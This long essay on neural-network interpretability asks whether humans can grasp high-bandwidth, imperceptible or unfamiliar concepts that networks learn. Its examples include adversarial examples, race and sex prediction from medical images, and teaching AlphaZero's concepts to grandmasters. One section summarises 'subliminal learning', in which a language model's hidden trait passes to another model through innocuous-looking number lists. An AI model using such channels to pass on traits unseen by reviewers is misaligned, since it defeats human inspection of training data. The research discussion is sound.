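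A researcher might describe this feature by naming its ten most important facts. Variance measures how much a quantity differs from case to case, and the variance of a sum of independent terms is the total of their individual variances. Each of the 200 terms here has a variance of 1, so the ten named facts account for 10/200, or 5%, of the sum's variance.

The effect on prediction is easy to calculate. If a person knows *k* of the facts and guesses that the feature is active whenever those facts add up to more than zero, the chance of being right is approximately

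$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{200}}$$

Ten facts give about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reaching 75% takes 100 facts, and reaching 90% takes 181. The person may understand every fact perfectly and still be unable to predict the feature from any description short enough to keep in mind.

This result depends heavily on the weights being equal in size. If ten of the facts had weights of size 3 and the other 190 had weights of size 0.3, those ten would account for 84% of the variance and predict the feature about 87% of the time. The facts also have to be independent. If most of them tended to be true of the same people, such as those with steady jobs, then "has a steady job" might be a good summary.

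The signs of the weights matter too. If every weight were +1, the rule would be "more than half of these facts are true". With mixed signs, the rule must also specify whether each fact counts for or against, which takes 200 bits if the signs follow no pattern. But if people would see every fact that counts in favour as evidence of reliability, and every fact that counts against as evidence of unreliability, a reader could work out the signs from common sense, and one sentence could replace the 200 bits.

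A network would plausibly learn sums like this one, because adding up many weak pieces of evidence is a good way to make predictions. Such a sum is also easy to name after what it helps to predict. If it helps to predict whether people repay their loans, we might call it "creditworthiness". But if the network weights facts in ways that no human would expect, someone who knows the name still can't predict which applicants will get a high total.

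### What happens when explanations get bigger

The psychological experiments mostly use small problems that people have to solve in their heads, whereas someone interpreting a network can keep the explanation on a screen. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how people cope with larger explanations that they can see while they work.

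The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments but excluded more than half, mostly for failing practice questions. The remaining participants read sets of logical rules that supposedly described aliens' food preferences or medical treatments. They used the rules to work out what a system would recommend, to check a recommendation, or to say whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The rules stayed on the screen the whole time.

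The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 10 and the number of items in each rule's output from 2 to 5. Increases in length like these added around 10 seconds to people's response times. In other experiments, the rules used one to five new intermediate concepts, each standing for a combination of simpler conditions. Each new concept added about 6 seconds, so going from one to five added more than 20. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

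Lage's participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably compensated for harder questions by working more slowly. Halford's participants also had the graphs in front of them, but by the five-way problem they were guessing. The results seem to differ because Lage's participants could check one rule at a time, while Halford's problems were designed so that people had to consider all the variables together. If so, keeping the information in view helps when a person can divide the problem into steps, but otherwise may not help at all.

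We can't extrapolate very far from either study. The largest rule set that Lage and colleagues tested had ten lines, and people probably wouldn't remain accurate with thousands. The evidence on size is also mixed. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found larger models of house prices harder to simulate, and others in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable.

### Why chunking isn't free

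Chunking is the obvious way around a limit of four items. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught himself to convert binary digits into larger units. Under one scheme, he remembered 101 as "5", 000 as "0", and so on. Smith could remember 12 octal digits (digits from 0 to 7), so grouping binary digits in threes let him remember 36 of them. With larger groups he reached about 40, more than four times the usual span. The sequences didn't need a pattern, because he had a name ready for every possible group.

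But Smith had drilled himself thoroughly. Other participants who studied a scheme for only five or ten minutes improved less than expected from their memory for octal digits. Miller suggested that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people will miss part of the next group while still converting the last one.

Lage and colleagues may have found the same problem. They sometimes defined an intermediate concept once and used its name in the rules, and other times wrote out the full combination of conditions wherever it was needed. People took longer with the names, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the food version, although the researchers had expected the names to help. Until someone has learned a new name, it doesn't work as a chunk, and they have to look up what it means.

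Remembering the parts is also different from judging what they mean together. Smith could repeat 40 binary digits, but this wouldn't have helped him apply an arbitrary rule to them. A chunk makes a concept easier to understand only if the concept depends on the chunk as a whole, so the person can ignore its parts. People are good at finding such chunks when the material has structure. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences*, reports that people use abstract patterns to remember sequences more efficiently and carry those patterns over to new sequences.

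Networks may contain this kind of structure too. In *Concept-guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for chunks in a network's activity. They define a chunk as a group of activations that stay close to a typical pattern in some subset of the neurons. They found patterns for cheese and cake in several language models, and one for a sequence of events in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it, and reacts. When they inserted the cheese pattern into the language model Llama, the model started writing about cheese.

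These results show that one word can describe a pattern spread over many neurons, so the number of neurons that carry a concept is a poor guide to how many parts a person would have to think about. But people already had words for cheese and cake, so these examples can't show whether people would come to recognize other patterns in the same networks as familiar chunks.

### Paper, spreadsheets and understanding

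Working-memory limits mostly apply to what people can do without aids. Cowan deliberately excluded experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could look back and refill their memory. In *Dispelling the magic*, a commentary on Cowan's article, Taatgen argued that memory capacity isn't a basic quantity and that a theory should explain how it arises from the interaction between a person and their environment. On that view, someone with a notebook could well have a different limit from someone without one.

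With an aid such as a spreadsheet, someone could enter the 200 weights and the facts about an applicant and predict the bank's feature correctly every time. The list of weights is also much shorter than a list of cases, since 200 yes/no facts have about 10<sup>60</sup> combinations. But the list of weights is a copy of a small piece of the network, and someone can use the copy without understanding it.

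If someone accidentally reversed the signs of 20 of the 200 weights, the spreadsheet would be wrong about one applicant in five. A person who knew that evidence of reliability counts in an applicant's favour would quickly notice that missed payments were raising the total, but a spreadsheet user who relied only on the numbers would have no reason to suspect a mistake, even though both had made perfect predictions until then.

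So the objection from external aids refutes the claim that people can't *predict* a high-bandwidth concept. If predicting a concept from a compact description is enough to interpret it, the bank's feature is interpretable, and only concepts close to an arbitrary table are not. If interpretation also requires a person to have some idea of what the concept should do, a sum with patternless weights remains uninterpreted no matter how good the software is. The stricter standard seems better for finding errors in a network. People who disagree about high-bandwidth concepts may simply be applying different standards.

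### Splitting a concept into layers

A network with many layers doesn't compute everything in one step, so perhaps a person could follow a large concept through its intermediate stages. This works very well for some rules. Take a rule over 20 parts, and suppose that the parts fall into five groups of four, that each group produces a single yes or no, and that a final rule combines the five answers:

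$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{20})=g\big(h_1(x_1,\dots,x_4),\dots,h_5(x_{17},\dots,x_{20})\big)$$

Each group of four parts needs a table with 16 entries, and the rule that combines the five groups needs one with 32. That makes 112 entries in total, instead of the 1,048,576 in a single table, and a person never has to consider more than five things at once. But only a tiny fraction of the rules over 20 parts split up this way. A layered network won't necessarily learn one of them, because each neuron can draw on hundreds of neurons in the previous layer.

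The bank's sum is easy to split up because addition can be done in any order. We could divide the 200 facts into 20 groups of ten and add up the subtotals. This makes the arithmetic manageable, but it doesn't make the concept more meaningful. Any other grouping would give the same total, and there may be no reason why the facts in a group belong together. Splitting the sum would help people understand it if, for example, one group turned out to measure how stable the applicant's income is. Decomposition makes a concept interpretable when the intermediate results are interpretable, and the objection was supposed to establish that they are.

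### Recognising a dog without a definition

Almost everyone can recognise a dog, but hardly anyone can define one in a way that includes every breed and excludes wolves. People must be combining many visual details, and they do so effortlessly. Miller made a similar point about his own findings, noting that people who can identify only about six tones by pitch can also identify several hundred faces and several thousand words.

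He explained this partly by the number of ways faces and words differ. In one experiment he described, tones varied in six properties at once, including pitch, loudness and location, with five possible values for each, which made 15,625 different tones. Listeners rated each property separately, and their answers contained enough information to tell about 150 tones apart without error. Adding more properties made people less accurate about each one but increased the total information they took in.

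The premise about people is therefore true of deliberate reasoning but not of perception. People can predict what others will call a dog, so the concept meets the prediction standard. If a network has a feature for dogs, the word "dog" explains it because readers can already recognise dogs. The concept of a dog is therefore not high-bandwidth, however many details go into recognising one.

A person might also learn to recognise a concept that has no name by looking at many examples and being told which ones fit it. They could then predict when it applies without being able to state a rule. Feldman's participants had trouble with an awkward rule about only three features, but they had at most 20 seconds to study each species, whereas people learn about dogs over years. Practice seems less likely to work for the bank's 200 facts, because people would have to read them one by one instead of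 taking them in at a glance. A researcher could turn the facts into a picture, perhaps a face whose features change with the applicant's details, but viewers would have to be able to see the differences that matter.

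## Concepts built on what humans cannot perceive

People learn to recognise dogs from details they can already see. An unrecognisable concept depends on properties that people can't perceive, so more practice may not help them recognise it, even if the concept has only one part.

People can miss a property for three reasons. It may lie outside the human senses, like ultraviolet light or the calls of most bats. It may be too faint, like a difference of one brightness level out of 256 between neighbouring pixels. Or people may see it but never pay attention to it, like the exact angle of a blood vessel at the back of the eye. Anyone can perceive an overlooked property once somebody points it out. But researchers often can't tell which kind they are dealing with, because in all three cases they look at the examples and find nothing in common.

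Properties that human senses can't detect at all probably matter least in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Engineers built cameras and screens to suit human eyes, so a standard photograph records only red, green and blue light, and a network can't find ultraviolet patterns in it. But a network can detect properties too faint for people to notice, because it receives the brightness of every pixel as an exact number and can add up tiny differences over thousands of pixels.

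### Fine stripes and broad shapes

Many of these faint properties involve spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A row of pixels with the values 101, 99, 101, 99 and so on is a uniform grey of 100 plus stripes of strength 1 that repeat every two pixels. These are the finest stripes a digital picture can hold, so they have a high spatial frequency. A sky that slowly brightens from left to right has a low spatial frequency.

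The Fourier transform splits any picture into stripes of every width and direction and gives the strength of each. Rebuilding the picture without the narrow stripes, called high frequencies, makes it look blurred. Removing the wide stripes, or low frequencies, leaves mostly edges, fine texture and noise, often too faint for people to make out.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They showed eight test pictures for which a trained network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. People can barely see the high-frequency part, and to them the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original.

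Those eight pictures are selected examples, and another experiment in the same paper gives contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues trained new networks on either the low or the high frequencies of each picture, then tested them on ordinary pictures. Networks trained on low frequencies classified between 62% and 77% correctly, depending on where the researchers divided low from high, while those trained on high frequencies classified between 9% and 20% correctly, when guessing gives 10%. The high-frequency networks had classified at least 94% of their training pictures correctly, so they had mostly learned details that didn't help with ordinary pictures. The comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because the test pictures contained low frequencies that were absent from their training. Still, the results suggest that fine detail alone is a poor guide to what is in a picture, and that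 a network uses it mainly alongside the broad shapes.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a network that locates objects in larger photographs. Removing the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, lowered its score from 35.6% to 27.5%. With only the high frequencies, it scored 10.7%. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, the network recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, and the researchers could see no reason why.

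### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. A photograph of a dog may look the same to a person after the change, but a network that used to recognise the dog now classifies it as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such changes work by altering patterns that really help tell cats from dogs but that people can't see. Many researchers had regarded these errors as a malfunction.

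They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. This is broader than a variable inside a network. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data, so a useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ:

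$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here, inf is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, but its value in the second is below zero.

A feature can be very useful and still invisible, as an invented example shows. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. Suppose a fixed list assigns a plus or a minus to each of the 3,072 positions. In pictures of one class, the numbers are on average one brightness level above normal at the plus positions and one level below normal at the minus positions. In the other class, these shifts are reversed. Other variation between pictures shifts each number at random, typically by 10 levels. The feature adds up the differences from normal at the plus positions and subtracts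 those at the minus positions.

A single number predicts the class only 54% of the time. But over all 3,072 positions the pattern contributes 3,072 to the sum, while the random shifts mostly cancel and typically contribute only 10 × √3072, or about 554. So the sum almost never has the wrong sign, and the feature's usefulness is about 0.98. An attacker who may change each number by two levels, which nobody would notice, can lower the sum by 6,144. That turns 3,072 into −3,072 and the usefulness into −0.98. (In real photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together and by much more than 10 levels, so a real pattern wouldn't work out this neatly.)

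### Training on labels that look wrong

To check whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a collection until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the altered pictures look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

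In one version, they chose each new label at random, so the visible contents of a picture were almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible contents would then call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new networks classified these shares of the ordinary test photographs correctly:

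| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

So the networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which no person could see a cat. Even under the fixed rule, where the visible contents favoured the wrong answer, they did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing.

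Different networks may learn the same invisible patterns, which could explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. Alterations made to fool the original network worked most often on the types that learned most from these pictures.

Work by Wang and colleagues suggests that at least some of these patterns are fine detail. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had smoother filters in their first layer, which makes them less sensitive to high frequencies, where fine detail lies. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters by hand raised its accuracy under one type of attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its accuracy on normal pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%.

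Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network. This doesn't follow from their definitions, which cover only small changes to the input and not whether anyone can describe the feature. In the invented example, the usefulness would still be 0.98 if the pluses and minuses alternated from column to column. The feature would then detect stripes one pixel wide, which a person can describe completely in one short sentence.

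The experiment also didn't isolate any single concept. It showed that networks can use information people can't see, but not whether they represent it as a few compact concepts, as thousands of them, or as something spread across the whole network.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

In a discussion of the paper published by the journal *Distill* later in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations leak a little visible information, which could give a network trained on the randomly labelled pictures a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the fixed-rule version, because the visible contents there mostly favour the wrong class.

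Goh also noticed that the formal definition is too broad. For example, a feature could be the sum of how furry something looks, which is robust and useful, and a useless pattern that an attacker can easily change. This sum fits the definition because it is useful on average and an attacker can reverse it, but all its useful information comes from visible fur. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such features couldn't explain their results, because a network trained on them wouldn't have recognised ordinary photographs.

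Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and from which a new network learns almost nothing. Some adversarial examples are therefore just bugs, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these patterns are something in the world that science could study or artefacts of the way networks process data. An artefact can be a good predictor. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun was, even though the flare isn't part of the scene.

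In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patterns are useful beyond the kind of training they came from. Following a procedure from the original paper, they made one set of pictures containing only the features of a standard network, which look like noise, and another containing only the features of a network trained to resist attacks, which have recognisable edges and colours. They then trained new networks on each set, either with labels or with one of three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. For each method, they compared the result with its result on ordinary photographs.

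On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, training with labels on the noise-like pictures kept 64.5% of the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. The noise-removal method kept only 14.1% on the noise-like pictures but 86.1% on the recognisable ones. Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and so not "real" features.

This is good evidence that the patterns don't capture much about what cats and dogs are like. It matters less for interpretability, because a network can rely on a shortcut as heavily as on anything else, and explaining the network then requires explaining the shortcut. Li's result does give some reason to expect fewer such patterns in networks trained without labels.

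### Race in X-rays

Medical images provide examples in which nobody is trying to fool the network. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe it is impossible to tell this from an X-ray.

The researchers measured success with the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who belongs to a group than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on collections of X-rays that weren't used in training.

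Gichoya and colleagues tested whether known differences between patients could explain how the models predicted race from medical images. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Black patients have a higher average bone density than White patients, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, where dense bone appears. In one collection of images, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96.

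They also trained networks on filtered X-rays. The networks still did well without the low frequencies, even on images so degraded that the radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Removing the high frequencies reduced performance sharply only when the images were very blurred. Predictions from one ninth of an image were usually almost as good as predictions from the whole, and even predictions from images of 4 by 4 pixels were better than guessing.

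These results show that information about race is spread through the image in many overlapping forms, so there may be no single cue to find. They leave open whether the original networks relied on fine detail, because the researchers trained a new network for each kind of filtered image.

Researchers have since explained part of this cue. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe earlier work that predicted race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, though less accurately than from whole images. They also cite evidence that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a lot. A radiologist can easily understand that direction, so this part of the cue was overlooked rather than imperceptible.

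People can understand a concept without being able to perceive the cue a network uses to detect it. If a network contains a feature for the patient's race, the concept is familiar to everybody, and a person with the patient's medical record could usually predict when the feature is active without looking at the X-ray. But people can't predict it from the image. They also couldn't tell from the record when the network was about to make a mistake, because in those cases the record and the feature disagree.

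The evidence is mixed on whether networks that diagnose disease use race. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to recognise diseases, then trained a probe to read race from their internal activations. The probe reached an AUC of 0.64 on images from the same collection and 0.62 on images from another. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the second figure to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. A probe can't show that a network uses the information it contains. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work that found about as much race information in a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic networks rely on race very little, if at all. But Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports that diagnostic models seem to use race, gender and age as shortcuts. To settle the question, someone would have to alter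 the race information inside a diagnostic network and see whether its diagnoses changed.

### Sex from photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. Ophthalmologists normally can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and when Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, they did no better than chance.

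Three years after Poplin's paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Other researchers have since come close to replicating it. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94 in Malay, Chinese and Indian patients.

To find out what the network was using, Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that contributed most to each prediction, although such maps don't show which features within a region matter. Ophthalmologists who didn't know which prediction each map was for reviewed 100 images, and for sex the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from separate, smaller networks, which may have used different cues from the main one. The multiethnic study also found that photographs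 centred on the optic disc worked best. But in people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found highlights around the optic disc for men and in the macula, the central part of the retina, for women.

Measurements that people can name have had more success. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted young adults' sex with an AUC of 0.78 from the angles of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the colour around it. On average, women's retinas were greener and bluer, with a more oval disc and one artery running closer to the centre of vision. Ophthalmologists can see all these features but had no reason to compare them between men and women.

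That leaves the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. The gap could come from more overlooked measurements, faint differences, or a better way of combining the known measurements. Overlooked measurements seem quite likely, because the 26 ophthalmologists improved a great deal after Delavari and colleagues taught them some features that a network had helped to find.

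### Lists of numbers that carry a trait

Text can also carry signals that humans cannot perceive, even though every letter is visible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers like 845, 778, 982. The researchers train a second model, the student, on the lists alone, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats and answers in the style of a cat lover.

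Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. Others found it in a model from Google's Gemma family. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that adjusts a model with little computation by training small additions to its weights. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its training procedure, which makes it hard to know how far this explanation applies to the OpenAI models.

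A person could see every digit in the lists and still learn nothing about cats, so the limits of human senses don't hide the trait. If the numbers contain a pattern, it is presumably a slight statistical tendency spread over very many lists, which makes it more like a high-bandwidth concept than an unrecognisable one. The text may not express a concept at all. Cloud and colleagues didn't see the effect when the teacher and student were built on different base models, as we would expect if the numbers contain no general code for "cat" and only shift one particular set of weights in a certain direction.

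Subliminal learning shows that people can't always tell from reading training data what a network will learn from it. But the claim about influential concepts concerns variables inside the trained network, and what the student network learns in this case, a preference for cats, is easy to describe.

### Instruments and false colour

One objection to all of these examples is that people understand many things they can't perceive. People can't see ultraviolet light, but a camera can record it and display it as a visible colour, such as yellow. They can then see the markings that ultraviolet light reveals on flowers, and predict which flowers have them. Similarly, radiologists can't see X-rays, so they use images in which shades of grey show how much radiation passed through the body.

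The objection is even stronger for a digital network, because its entire input is a list of numbers that a person can print and read. In that sense, no property of the input is completely hidden from people, however faint it looks on a screen. The open questions are whether the concept has a short description and whether a person can use it.

People can sometimes interpret a concept very well even though they cannot see it unaided, if a program makes it visible. Suppose a feature measures the energy in a frequency band that contains only stripes repeating every two pixels, and is active when that energy is above 4. Energy grows with the square of the stripes' strength, so stripes of strength 1 have an energy of 1 and do not activate the feature, while stripes of strength 3 have an energy of 9 and do. Nobody could see stripes this faint in an ordinary photograph, but a simple program can delete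 everything outside the band and multiply what is left by 40. The weaker stripes then swing 40 levels above and below grey, and the stronger ones 120. After a few examples, a person could predict from the display when the feature is active and explain in one sentence that it detects strong stripes one pixel wide.

Now suppose that the 3,072 pluses and minuses follow no regular order. Amplifying a single picture won't reveal them, because the random shifts are ten times as large and grow along with them. Averaging 1,000 pictures from the same class shrinks the random shifts from 10 levels to about 0.3, while the pattern of pluses and minuses stays at 1. A program can then amplify the average and put it on a screen, where anyone can see the pattern.

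They see coloured speckle. The only way to describe it is to list which positions are plus and which are minus, which takes 3,072 bits. Nobody can hold the speckle in mind and compare it with a new picture by eye. Part of it would be enough, because each position gives a separate clue about the class. About 165 positions predict the class 90% of the time, and about 540 predict it 99% of the time. But even 165 unrelated plus and minus signs are far more than working memory can hold.

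A program could compute the sum and show it on a dial, but the dial would be no better than the spreadsheet for the bank's 200 facts, because people could use either one without understanding it. The instrument solves the problem of perception but not the problem of bandwidth.

Perception still matters, though, because it supplies ready-made chunks such as the shape of a dog. It supplies none for very fine detail, so someone might have to describe a fine pattern piece by piece, even if it is no more complicated than a dog's shape. A good display can sometimes avoid this by shifting the pattern into a range that people perceive well, as when a biologist slows down a recording of a bat until its calls are low enough to hear. This works only if the slowed or enlarged pattern has a structure that people can pick up. When the radiologists in Gichoya's study looked at X-rays reduced to their high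 frequencies, they couldn't even tell what kind of image they were seeing, although a network could predict race from the same images.

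## Unfamiliar concepts that people can learn

Ophthalmologists couldn't tell a man's retina from a woman's until someone taught them features that a neural network had helped find. Before that, nobody could have known whether they were unable to learn the concept or just hadn't learned it yet. The same uncertainty applies to network features that nobody can explain today, and the most direct way to reduce it is to try teaching someone the concept.

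Chess suits such an attempt because people have studied the game for centuries and left a good record of their concepts, and because programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

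### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations and picks a move.

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain plans, so they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had explored and rejected. If a plan serves some concept, such as making the pieces more active, that concept should be more strongly present at every step of the preferred continuation. They assumed that a concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, and looked for the smallest $v$ that meets this condition:

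$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of a rejected one, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small tends to make most of them zero. In practice there must also be a minimum gap between the two sides of each condition, because otherwise $v = 0$ would satisfy them all.

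Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the preferred activation minus the rejected one is (1, 2) after one move and (−1, 3) after two. If the dot product of $v$ with each difference must be at least 1, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is $v$ = (0, 0.5), which gives dot products of 1 and 1.5. This solution gives zero weight to the first neuron, which was higher in the preferred activation once and lower once, and positive weight to the second, which was higher both times.

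For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compared each preferred continuation with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which makes it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

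To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The inputs themselves covered nearly the same number (728 and 730), so more varied positions probably don't explain the gap. They treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. It is very rough, because a direction needn't be a concept, but it was a reasonable way to choose layers.

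### The concepts that never reached the grandmasters

Many of the vectors from this search were useless for teaching because they represented ideas that players already know or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred continuation satisfies the vector's conditions. As the student, they used a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training that chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

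Students that trained on a concept's prototypes did better on new prototypes than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also did better on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was general chess skill.

The second filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the $k$ main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the $k$ main directions in human games:

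$$\text{novelty}(k)=E_{\text{human}}(k)-E_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

Each $E$ is the error left by the best possible reconstruction. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.08. The researchers kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every $k$ they tried.

The "human" directions in this test are AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games. The filter therefore selects concepts that are absent from those games, though humans may still know some of them. For example, a grandmaster might understand a manoeuvre but never play it because it seems too risky.

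The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates remain.

Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% rejection rate to their rule for choosing the student, which requires a version of AlphaZero whose choices differ from the finished version's on most of the prototypes. A concept might therefore fail because the available students had already partly learned it, so the figure is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable. Nobody has sorted the discarded vectors into familiar concepts, meaningless ones and ones too hard to teach.

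Still, the grandmasters saw only concepts that an earlier version of the same network had already learned from examples. Their success could show that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but it provides almost no evidence about the discarded ones, which would include any that can't be taught by example. Passing this filter also doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept, because the earlier version may already have had most of the background that a human lacks.

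### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held current or former world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. First they tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or explanations. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

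| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

With only four puzzles per concept, scores can easily change by chance. A player who learned nothing and always had a 40% chance of solving a puzzle would score higher the second time on about 36% of concepts and lower on another 36%, or roughly five rises and five falls among 13 concepts. The observed eight rises and two falls look better than chance, but not by a large margin.

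Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would almost rule out luck. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

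The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles in between, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

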